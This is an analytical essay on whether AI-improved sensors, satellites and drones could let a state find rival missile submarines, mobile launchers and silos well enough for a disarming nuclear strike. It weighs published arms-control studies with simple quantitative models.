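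Continuous tracking avoids this problem by adding new sightings before the old ones become useless. Each time a sensor reports something, a program has to decide whether the report comes from a submarine it is already tracking, a different submarine or no submarine at all. A series of false alarms can look like the path of a real vessel. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power if false alarms are dense enough. This limits what any AI could contribute, because a more intelligent program can't recover information that the sensors never collected.

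To destroy a submarine, an attacker needs its recent position as well as a weapon. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles, or 3.6 kilometres. At 5 knots, a submarine covers that distance in about 23 minutes. If the weapon takes ten minutes to arrive, the attacker has 13 minutes to process the sighting and give the order, assuming the position was exact. The attacker would have to meet this deadline for every submarine at about the same time. With only a day-old sighting, it would need almost 3,800 such weapons to cover the area the submarine could have reached, more than twice the number of warheads the United States deploys.

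An attacker without any sightings faces a longer search. In one of Stefanick's examples, ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He makes the task artificially easy by assuming that the hunters know which fifth of the area each target is in, never mistake noise for a submarine and meet no resistance. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. But a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already checked, so the chance of finding any one of them within *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63). That chance reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is 77 per cent by then, and only about 10 per cent after 60 days.

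In the same model, if AI doubled the detection range of sonar, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 to about 45 per cent. That would help greatly in a long war but much less in a surprise attack, because the hunters would spend two months in their rival's home waters and still probably miss at least one submarine.

### Following submarines with drones

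A hunter can avoid the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. Pimpale suggests using underwater drones, which are cheaper than attack submarines and attract less attention. He thinks AI could make them autonomous enough for this. Their limited autonomy is an obstacle today, since a drone far from home has to cope with currents, fishing nets, shallow water and ice while following a target it can barely hear.

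Energy is another obstacle. Stefanick reports a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about twelve days. An American patrol lasts 60 to 90 days, so drones would have to follow the submarine in relay. Nobody would know in advance where each handover would take place, so Stefanick imagines replacements waiting throughout the patrol area. If each drone can signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair.

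The number of drones needed depends on how far they can signal, not how far they can travel. With a signalling range of 50 kilometres, 4,000 would be enough, but the submarine could hear the louder signals more easily. Stefanick doubts that even a 10-kilometre signal would go undetected. Mass production could make the fleet cheaper, but it would not make the signals harder to hear.

Pimpale proposes small nuclear power sources so that one drone could follow a submarine for much longer. Stefanick expects a reactor-powered drone would need all the quieting equipment of a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much as one.

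### What the United States achieved in the Cold War

The United States once tracked a rival's missile submarines on a large scale with the help of SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones described in *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000). The original arrays had 40 microphones along 1,000 feet of cable. By 1981, public accounts listed 36 installations, in places as far apart as Norway, Japan and Diego Garcia.

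According to *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, satellites and intercepted signals showed that a Soviet submarine was preparing to sail, seabed arrays detected it on its way out, and an American attack submarine then tried to follow it. The American crew stayed close behind, where the Soviet submarine's own noise made them hardest to hear. A library of recordings helped them recognise individual submarines.

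Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled tracking submarines so well that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles had been much more successful than most analysts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence remains secret, and no war tested whether the United States could have sunk the submarines it tracked.

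Geography made early Soviet missile submarines much easier to find. Their missiles had short ranges, so submarines from the northern ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The submarines were also noisy. Cote finds that by some measures the American advantage over the generation of Soviet submarines that entered service in 1968 had grown by the early 1970s.

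Neither condition lasted. The Delta class carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, so these submarines could stay near home, protected by the Soviet navy. American forces adapted for a while, using microphone arrays towed by ships and taps on Soviet undersea cables. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union deployed nuclear submarines that were truly quiet. American officials had foreseen this in the 1960s. They told Congress that their lead came from patient engineering and that a rival could eventually match it.

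Even at its best, this tracking fell short of a disarming capability. It occupied a large part of the US attack submarine fleet, which numbered 96 in 1985, and it did not threaten the roughly 1,400 Soviet missile silos. Being able to follow a submarine also does not guarantee being able to sink it before it can fire. Jeremiah claimed only that the United States could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet submarine force at short notice.

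The United States has probably since lost even that ability. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis began. He wanted American submarines to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

### Protected waters, decoys and jamming

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended home waters known as bastions. Aircraft, warships, mines and seabed sensors there can threaten any attack submarine that enters. A state can also use active sonar freely near its own coast. It can put the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others, so an intruder hears the pulse but cannot tell where the receivers are.

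The longer an intruder searches, the more likely it is that the target state will find it. If both searches are random, the chance that the target state succeeds first is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is its detection rate and *b* is the intruder's. A state that lays enough sensors to make *a* three times *b* therefore has a 75 per cent chance of finding the intruder first. An intruder that has found a missile submarine is still at risk, because the submarine can lead it past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

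Decoys make the search slower. Rubin, a Russian design bureau, advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. Nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. A much simpler decoy could play a recording of a submarine, which would be hard to tell from a real one at long range in shallow water.

The decoys slow a search more when hunters meet them often and take longer to dismiss each one. If a crew meets a decoy after every ten hours of searching and takes ten hours to investigate it, the search takes twice as long as it would without decoys. If AI let the crew identify each decoy in one hour, the search would take only 10 per cent longer. AI could also produce more convincing decoys, though Stefanick expects only a modest improvement because recordings already work well.

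The target state can also jam radar satellites, either by overwhelming the radar with noise or by inserting false targets into its images. The second method uses less power but requires knowing the satellite's position very accurately.

China is building sensors on a large scale. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's undersea expansion was arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a network in five layers, from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised sharing tracking data in real time during a joint exercise. Graham and Singer see the network as a threat to American and allied submarines and expect China to extend it to other seas. In the western Pacific, it mainly endangers attack submarines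 that come to hunt Chinese submarines, and American missile submarines can patrol elsewhere.

### American, Russian and Chinese submarines

The table compares the three fleets, using Stefanick's assessments.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probably the quietest in the world | Newest class may be close to American levels | Noisier in a 2009 American estimate, but improving |
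| Patrol area | Tens of millions of square kilometres in the Atlantic and Pacific | About 3 million, mainly in the Barents, Kara and Okhotsk seas | About 3 million, from the Yellow Sea to the South China Sea |
| Main protection | Quietness and distance | Bastions | Bastions |
| Main exposure | Leaving port | Northern bases within 200 kilometres of NATO territory | Shallow water, and exits to the Pacific watched by the United States and Japan |

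An American attacker would therefore know roughly where to look but would have to work in hostile waters, while a Chinese attacker would have to search an area about ten times as large. Pimpale can't say which task would be easier. Stefanick considers American submarines at sea essentially invulnerable, and thinks the safety of the other two fleets depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States commits and how early. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would need the same submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its own carriers.

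In peacetime, an attacker would usually have to find only one Chinese missile submarine. Under Stefanick's generous assumptions, ten attack submarines would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding a single submarine within 60 days. Following it from port would be quicker. China could make this much harder by sending out more submarines.

### How long submarines will stay hidden

Stefanick forecasts that missile submarines will remain reliable for retaliation over "the next 20 years and beyond". He argues that they will stay difficult to find and track, and that the target state can disrupt every stage of the search. He also expects new sensors and drones to help protect submarines before they help hunt them, because they are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. He expects both sides' technology to improve in parallel. Sanchez also thinks a threat to these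 submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

Pimpale challenges the assumption of parallel progress, arguing that a state with much better AI might gain many years' advantage in sensors. He estimates that it could build a surveillance system in two to four years, while a new submarine would take five to seven even if AI did most of the design work. This is a reasonable objection to Stefanick's second argument. But a rival can respond without building new submarines, by ordering its existing ones to move more slowly or dive deeper, or by deploying decoys.

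An AI lead helps less with the physical limits. Stefanick expects any ocean-wide tracking system to be visible long before it is ready. Pimpale suggests hiding one by secretly adding radar transmitters to Starlink, the American network of communications satellites. That might conceal the system's purpose, but it would still depend on detecting wakes that slow, deep submarines may not leave.

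## Finding mobile missile launchers on land

A mobile launcher on a road is easier to see than a submarine, because light and radar both reach it. But it can drive at about 60 kilometres an hour, more than six times as fast as a submarine moving at 5 knots, and it shares the roads with many ordinary trucks. To destroy a launcher, an attacker has to capture it in an image, recognise it, keep track of it until the next image, and land a warhead before it drives out of reach. The attacker must do this for every launcher at about the same time.

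### Satellite images

An attacker who wants to see a whole force at the same moment can't rely on cameras in orbit, because they need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that both conditions are met for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Using weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four would have been visible to cameras at once in only 64 of the 8,760 hours of 2021.

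Synthetic aperture radar, the imaging radar described in the previous section, works at night and through cloud. It can scan a wide strip coarsely or hold its beam on a small area to produce a sharp picture. Its basic form is designed for still scenes, so a moving truck appears blurred or in the wrong place.

Moving-target radar detects objects by their motion. The echo from an approaching object has a slightly higher frequency, and the echo from a receding one has a slightly lower frequency. This change is called the Doppler shift, and the radar picks out echoes whose shift differs from that of the ground. This is hard to do from orbit because the satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, about 400 times as fast as a truck carrying a launcher, so its own motion produces a much larger shift than the truck's. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has nevertheless detected cars moving at only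 8 kilometres an hour.

A launcher disappears from moving-target radar when it stops. The attacker then needs imaging radar to find the parked vehicle and has to work out whether it is the same one.

Satellites in low orbit also pass out of sight within minutes. The time until a satellite can look at the same place again is called the revisit time. Planet, an American company, had 21 camera satellites that together passed over a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average, in which time a launcher can drive 240 kilometres. Planet intends to increase this to 30 passes a day, which would cut the average revisit time to 48 minutes and the distance to 48 kilometres.

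### Recognising a launcher

AI helps most with sorting images, since satellites and aircraft already collect more than analysts can examine. Training data is fairly easy to get. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that China parades its launchers through Beijing, and that photographs of them and details such as their weight and speed are public.

A launcher rarely travels alone, which gives a program more to look for. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), a mobile missile needs a guard force with its own vehicles, and most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew for safety. These groups have to talk to each other, and an enemy can listen to their radio traffic. It can also follow the convoy with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phones. If several satellites pick up the same transmission,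 the enemy can work out where it came from.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a satellite network images 200,000 trucks, of which 100 are launchers, and a program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. It will report 99 launchers and about 200 ordinary trucks. The attacker must then look at all 300 again or attack them all, and will still miss one launcher. Better AI can reduce both kinds of error, but only if the images contain enough detail to tell the vehicles apart.

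### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a launcher sets off in an unknown direction just after a satellite has seen it. After time *t* at speed *v*, it could be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. If one warhead destroys any launcher within a radius *r*, covering the circle takes roughly (*vt*/*r*)² warheads. The table assumes a speed of 60 kilometres an hour and a lethal radius of 3 kilometres. In the last column, the launcher has to stay on one straight road but can go in either direction.

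| Time since the last sighting | Distance driven | Warheads, open country | Warheads, one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 11 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 20 km | 44 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 100 | 10 |
| 40 minutes | 40 km | 178 | 14 |

The open-country figures are slightly too low, because the circles must overlap to avoid leaving gaps, which takes at least a fifth more warheads. Real terrain usually reduces the number needed, since few launchers can cross mountains, marshes or forest at 60 kilometres an hour, and winding roads keep them closer to where they started. Junctions increase it. If five roads meet where the satellite last detected the launcher, after half an hour it could be anywhere on 150 kilometres of road, which would take about 25 warheads to cover.

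Fetter and Sankaran's estimates are similar. They think an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use different roads or drive off-road.

An attacker would not have enough warheads to do this against a large force. China has 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Covering the area each could reach in 10 minutes across open country would take about 1,450 warheads, slightly more than the United States deploys on all its land- and sea-based missiles. Covering the area each could reach in 30 minutes would take 13,200. Even if each launcher could move only along a single road, the 30-minute figure would be 1,320, which would leave almost nothing for China's silos. The total would be lower if launchers were close enough together for one warhead to threaten two of them.

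AI can shorten the time between taking an image and ordering a strike. If analysts take 20 minutes to find a launcher in an image and a weapon takes another 10 to arrive, the attacker needs 100 warheads in open country. If a program finds the launcher in one minute, the attacker needs about 13.

Software does not shorten a missile's flight, however. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range missiles fired from land or sea, and at hours for cruise missiles aimed at targets deep inside Russia or China. Even with instant analysis and a 20-minute flight, the attacker needs 44 warheads per launcher in open country. To use fewer, it must move its weapons closer, where the target state may notice them, or steer them after launch.

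Steering missiles towards moving launchers would require new weapons. The United States has avoided building nuclear missiles that accept instructions in flight, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its present warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. However, the United States fitted a manoeuvring warhead to a medium-range missile in the 1980s, and a state with a large AI lead and several years to prepare could probably build a force of steerable missiles. That force would depend on a data link that the target state would have strong reason to jam.

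### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

The best-known wartime attempt to hunt mobile launchers failed. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles at Israel and the Arab states of the Gulf from trucks that hid before and after each launch. American and allied aircraft made about 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets, and aircrews and special forces reported destroying around 100 launchers. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Many of the supposed launchers were probably decoys or other trucks.

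The coalition had advantages that a disarming attacker would lack. Its aircraft could circle over Iraq almost freely, and each Scud launch produced a flash that showed crews where to look, but a disarming strike has to find the launchers before they fire. The hunt may still have had some effect, since Iraq launched far fewer missiles after the first ten days or so.

Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, and armed drones can now stay over an area for many hours. In a later study for the US Air Force's Air University, Stanley recommended continuous surveillance that can tell targets apart before aircraft strike. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that scholars have relied too heavily on the Scud hunt. It cites more recent attacks on strategic forces and concludes that China's arsenal is significantly less survivable than policymakers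 might expect. Long and Green, whose history of Cold War intelligence is discussed in the previous section, take a similar view of mobile missiles.

### Lieber and Press's model of North Korea

Lieber and Press (2017) make the most influential case that a state can find an enemy's mobile launchers, in *The New Era of Counterforce*. To test whether such launchers can still evade detection, they modelled an American-led search for a small North Korean force that disperses from its shelters during a conflict.

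They began with a digital map of North Korea's roads and calculated which stretches a satellite could see from each position, given the mountains. They assumed that a military radar satellite could scan a strip 150 kilometres wide in enough detail to detect a moving truck, because a civilian satellite launched almost a decade earlier could do so. A strip that wide, centred on a garrison, includes every road within about two hours' drive. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula could see 90 per cent of the roads on average, and each satellite would make about two and a half such passes a day.

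About 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, shared between the United States and its allies, could pass over a given spot as often as every 24 minutes. A launcher can drive 24 kilometres in that time, so by the formula above an attacker would need 64 warheads to cover the area it could have reached in open country, or eight if it kept to a single road.

Lieber and Press then added drones. Four large surveillance drones circling 80 kilometres outside North Korea could see 54 per cent of its roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each able to fly for five minutes towards a suspicious vehicle and examine it from up to 50 kilometres away, could cover 84 per cent. Together the two groups could cover 97 per cent.

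That result measures how much of the road network the drones can see, not how many launchers they would find. Even if the drones found every launcher on a visible road, and each launcher had an independent 97 per cent chance of being on one, the chance of finding all the launchers in a force of ten would be about 74 per cent. For a force of 132, the size of China's intercontinental force, it would be about 2 per cent.

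North Korea is also an unusually favourable case for the attacker. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times, so drones outside their borders would see little of the interior, and both countries have much stronger air defences. Lieber and Press accept that wealthy states can keep their forces survivable at considerable cost. Their model supports the claim that a small, poor country will struggle to protect a few launchers, but it is much weaker evidence that Russia or China could be disarmed.

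### MacDonald's model of tracking

Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear engineer, asked in his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek*, whether satellites can keep track of an entire force over time, rather than how much of a road network they can see. He designed several constellations of radar satellites, simulated their orbits, and ran many randomised trials to see how often they would detect launchers. He also modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow, and calculated how many warheads it would take to cover the resulting areas. He applied this method to attacks on an opponent of equal strength and on a weaker one.

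He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also identified several cheap or already available ways to defeat the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable.

The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), an unsigned research plan, explains why tracking a launcher is much harder than seeing one. The attacker in effect keeps a probability map of where each launcher might be. An image of an empty road rules out some positions, but the possible positions spread out again during a gap in coverage. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, a crew can hide whenever one is overhead and drive only in the gaps. The crew can do this for days, while the attacker needs to know where all the launchers are when it decides to strike.

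With gaps of 24 minutes, a launcher that moves during three of them could be up to 72 kilometres away. In open country the attacker would then need 576 warheads to cover the area, nine times as many as after one gap.

Lieber and Press anticipated this tactic and replied that a crew would need precise information about the satellites' orbits, and that 24 minutes leaves little margin for error when a large truck is racing for cover. But a crew could drive for only 10 minutes, stop 10 kilometres away and have 14 minutes to spare. It would need a hiding place about every 10 kilometres, which a state can prepare in peacetime. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, argued that other scholars had underestimated mobile missiles because they assumed that crews would operate them badly.

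A satellite constellation large enough to leave no gaps in coverage would defeat this tactic. If Pimpale is right that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, MacDonald's system would cost a few tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could easily afford. The launchers would then depend on decoys, cover and jamming.

### Radar satellites in 2026

Gap-free coverage once looked far too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the system would have cost 33 to 46 billion dollars to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at about a billion dollars each.

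Satellites have since become much cheaper. ICEYE, a Finnish company, has launched 18 radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms each, cost 5 to 10 million dollars and can distinguish details 25 centimetres across. But each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites from 2007 would have covered, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones and cost 500 million to a billion dollars. The cost of surveying a square kilometre has therefore fallen much less than the price of a satellite. The main advantage of small satellites is their number, which shortens the gaps in coverage and means an enemy would have to shoot down more of them.

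Neither the United States nor China says how many military radar satellites it has in 2026. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said in 2025 that it had launched more than 200 satellites in two years, but not how many carry radar. Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to use space for surveillance and targeting. In 2023 China also placed a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, in a much higher orbit from which it can watch one region continuously. Its reported resolution is about 20 metres, so a launcher would appear as little more than a dot in its images.

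Either country may therefore have passed MacDonald's figure of 50 radar satellites, or may do so soon. That would not mean either can track launchers, because small radars cover less ground and the attacker still has to identify what they detect. Concern about China's progress is already affecting American planning for conventional war. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats it as an open question whether American missile trucks in the Pacific would survive, and argues that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial.

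### Netting, decoys and jamming

Many ways to hide a launcher are simple. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could cover roads with netting or build decoys, and Winter-Levy added that it could make its launchers drive faster. Under the formula above, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed in open country.

Metal netting over a road reflects radar and so hides any launcher underneath. The netting itself is visible, so an attacker could bomb every covered stretch. But a warhead with a lethal radius of 3 kilometres covers only 6 kilometres of road, so the attacker would need about 100 warheads for 600 kilometres of netting, even if it hid only one launcher. Tunnels are more expensive to build, but they also protect the launcher from blast, which shrinks the lethal radius. The attacker can try to block the entrances, but it must first find them all.

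If a state builds ten convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker has to follow or destroy eleven times as many vehicles. A state can also disguise its launchers as ordinary traffic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like a common articulated truck and weigh about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think no one could have picked it out from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads, even with the best satellite images. If the outside of the vehicle looked the same, better image recognition would not help, and the attacker would have to watch for something else, such as guards or radio signals.

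Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce false radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each genuine one. Launcher crews could also send very short bursts or use buried telephone lines.

Moving launchers short distances at night or under cloud hides them from cameras but not from radar, so a state facing a large radar constellation would also have to jam it or attack the satellites. Lalwani expects such attacks mainly in a crisis, since they would be very provocative in peacetime. Attacks would also be less effective against hundreds of small satellites than against a few large ones, because the surviving satellites would still provide some coverage and the owner could launch replacements.

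Lieber and Press doubt that these precautions will be enough. The states searching for launchers are usually richer than the states hiding them, and a state hiding launchers has to defeat many kinds of sensor at once. Some precautions also create new weaknesses. A launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Launchers that avoid roads near the coast, where drones can see them, are left with a smaller area that is easier to search.

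The Stanton Foundation's proposal is a good reply to the argument about many sensors. Only radar satellites can watch a large area from orbit at night and under cloud, so a state that blinds them reopens the gaps in coverage, whatever other satellites the attacker has. Drones and hidden ground sensors could fill some of those gaps, and might fill most of them over a country as small as North Korea. Over Russia or China, however, the drones would first have to survive the air defences, and the attacker would have to plant ground sensors along a very large number of roads.

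### Striking launchers in their garrisons

The attacker can best counter all these measures by striking in peacetime, while most launchers are still in their garrisons. It then needs no tracking, and one warhead may destroy several vehicles. pimpale therefore treats satellite tracking as important only if the target state has had warning. If the launchers disperse, he thinks satellites and AI could still locate most of them, but he concedes that the target state could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Locating most of them would not be enough to disarm China, since an attacker who found 90 per cent of its 132 intercontinental launchers would miss 13.

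Radar satellites are useful to this kind of attacker even if they can't follow a truck through the mountains. Fetter and Sankaran warn that the satellites could reveal crews preparing to leave, and that an attacker who believed war was imminent might then strike before the launchers got away. Launchers are also exposed on the road between a garrison and a hiding place. Lieber and Press note that China's plan to move its missiles to remote protected sites fails if the attacker has already identified the sites or sees the missiles in transit.

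A state can reduce this danger by keeping some launchers away from their garrisons at all times, much as Britain always keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea. If a dozen Chinese launchers were always in hiding, an attacker would have to track them even when there was no crisis. But China would have to move real warheads around its roads in peacetime, with guards and communications that might give the launchers away, and accept a greater risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch.

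## Hitting silos and cutting command before a launch order

Satellite images already show an attacker where the silos are. To destroy the missiles, its warheads must land close enough to the silos and arrive before the missiles launch. More accurate or faster weapons improve the attacker's chances. The attacker can also try to delay the launch order by attacking the sensors, leaders and communication links it depends on.

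### The chance of destroying a silo

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius, R, is the greatest distance at which an explosion still destroys the silo. If misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

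1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo if its lethal radius equals its CEP, and a 94 per cent chance if the radius is twice the CEP. Some missiles also fail to launch or break down in flight. If 90 per cent of them work, the 94 per cent chance falls to 84 per cent. Two such warheads on separate missiles have a 98 per cent chance, because the silo survives only if both fail.

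Those are good odds against one silo, but an attacker has to destroy hundreds. The table applies them to the 126 Russian, 343 Chinese and 400 American silos counted at the start of 2026.

| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Russian silos left, on average | Chinese silos left | American silos left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 20 | 54 | 63 |
| 2 | 98% | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

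An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would have about a 4 per cent chance of destroying every Russian silo and about a 0.02 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese one. Three per silo would raise the Chinese figure to 27 per cent, but would take 1,029 warheads, three-quarters of those the United States deploys on its land- and sea-based missiles. Many Chinese silos may be empty, which would help the attacker. If only 100 hold missiles, two warheads per silo would leave two or three missiles intact on average. But the attacker would still have to hit all 343 silos unless it knew which ones were loaded.

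These figures assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a single error in the guidance software could make hundreds of warheads miss, and debris from one explosion can destroy the next warhead to arrive, a problem called fratricide. Pimpale describes an earlier optimistic estimate, a secret American study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If the chance of destroying each silo had been 98 per cent, about 34 would have survived.

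### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

Once the lethal radius is twice the CEP, better accuracy adds little to the chance of success, because most of the remaining failures come from missiles that don't work. Better accuracy does let the attacker use smaller warheads. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so a missile twice as accurate has the same chance of destroying a silo with a warhead about one-eighth as powerful.

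Pimpale cites Lieber and Press, who noted in 2017 that many countries already had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres, though no intercontinental missile was that accurate. A 5-kiloton warhead with that accuracy could destroy a hardened silo. With a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, a 0.3-kiloton warhead, about one-fiftieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would be enough.

Smaller warheads could kill far fewer civilians. To destroy a silo with a large warhead, an attacker detonates it at ground level, which throws up radioactive dust that falls on people downwind. A 1986 study cited by Pimpale simulated half-megaton explosions on the American silos and projected 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and 2.2 to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale thinks 0.3-kiloton warheads would probably kill tens of thousands. He expects the lower death toll to make a first strike easier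 for leaders to contemplate. He also thinks AI could supply much of the guidance software the small warheads would need.

This estimate is probably too low for a complete disarming strike, which would also hit bomber bases. These are usually nearer to cities than silos are, and the 1986 study projected 4.2 to 6.7 million immediate deaths from attacks on them. Smaller warheads would reduce that figure too, because bomber bases are easier to damage than silos, but Pimpale gives no separate estimate for attacks on the bases.

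Very small warheads also leave little room for error. Suppose a warhead has a lethal radius of 30 metres and a CEP of 15 metres. If jamming or a software fault increases the CEP to 50 metres, its chance of destroying the silo falls from 94 to 22 per cent. An attacker worried about retaliation would have good reason to choose a larger warhead and accept more civilian deaths.

Critics have objected mainly to Lieber and Press's broader conclusion that whole arsenals are becoming vulnerable. In a letter to a physics newsletter, Carr and MacDonald agreed that many technologies were improving but wanted "much stronger evidence" that a dramatically new era was beginning. (MacDonald is the engineer who modelled the tracking of mobile launchers.) Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Lieber and Press in the journal *International Security*, wrote that the two had given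 no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were at risk. These objections are reasonable, but they weaken the argument about silos less, since a state can measure the accuracy of its missiles in test flights.

### How long a target state needs to launch

Even if an accurate warhead can destroy a silo, the missile inside can escape by launching before the warhead arrives. In that time, the target state has to detect the attack, report it to its leaders, work out who is attacking, decide how to respond, send the order and carry out the launch. The missile must then fly clear of the incoming explosions.

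Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars provide a second source of evidence, but only after the warheads rise above the horizon. The first American warning radars, which entered service in 1961, gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack by Soviet long-range missiles.

Few details of the later steps are public. Pimpale calls a decision within five minutes an optimistic assumption, and in a 2006 article Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15. If detection and reporting take four minutes, and sending the order and launching take three, the whole process takes 12 minutes with a five-minute decision and 22 with a 15-minute one. The next table compares those totals with approximate flight times.

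| Attacking weapon | Flight time | Five-minute decision | Fifteen-minute decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile from the attacker's territory | 30 minutes | 18 minutes to spare | 8 minutes to spare |
| Submarine missile fired near the coast at a target 3,000 km away | 10 minutes | 2 minutes late | 12 minutes late |
| The same missile fired at a coastal target | Under 5 minutes | At least 7 minutes late | At least 17 minutes late |

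### Whether ten-minute weapons would arrive in time

Pimpale concludes from flight times like these that weapons arriving in under 10 minutes would leave too little time to launch on warning. Flight times that short are physically plausible. If we ignore air resistance, the curvature of the Earth and engine burn time, a missile fired at an angle θ to the horizontal reaches a target at distance d in √(2d tan θ/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a target 3,000 kilometres away, an ordinary 45-degree launch takes about 13 minutes. A 25-degree launch takes about nine, but the missile has to be 14 per cent faster.

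This flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, tends to reduce accuracy because the warhead spends longer in dense air. If the CEP grew from half the lethal radius to the full radius, the chance of a kill would fall from 94 to 50 per cent, before allowing for missiles that fail.

The attacker also needs enough submarines near the target. Hitting each Russian silo with two warheads would take 252 warheads, which three or four fully loaded American submarines could carry. Doing the same to China's silos would take 686 warheads on seven to nine submarines, about as many as the United States normally has at sea. All of them would have to leave their usual patrol areas and gather within range at the same time. Pimpale thinks a submarine could plausibly come within a hundred miles of the coast, but acknowledges that each additional submarine increases the risk of discovery.

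A submarine can't fire all its missiles at once. If it launches one every 15 seconds, the last of its 20 missiles leaves almost five minutes after the first. With a 10-minute flight, that last missile would arrive about 15 minutes after the attack began. A target state that needed only 12 minutes to launch its own missiles could already have emptied the silo.

Only targets in the submarines' first wave are at risk of destruction within 10 minutes. In their 2006 article, Lieber and Press counted 799 aim points in Russia and estimated that an attacker would need 2,890 warheads to cover them. Submarines could not carry that many, so the attack they modelled also used bombers, cruise missiles and land-based missiles. If the attacker fires its land-based missiles at the same time as its submarine missiles, the land-based warheads arrive about 20 minutes after the first explosions. If it fires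 them 20 minutes earlier so that everything lands together, the launches give the target state half an hour's warning.

Pimpale's claim is most convincing for an American attack on Russian silos, because a few submarines could cover them all, and less convincing for an attack on China's more numerous silos. China could not yet do the same to the United States. Its six submarines carry 72 warheads in total, which would destroy about 61 of the 400 American silos even if every submarine reached the American coast unnoticed.

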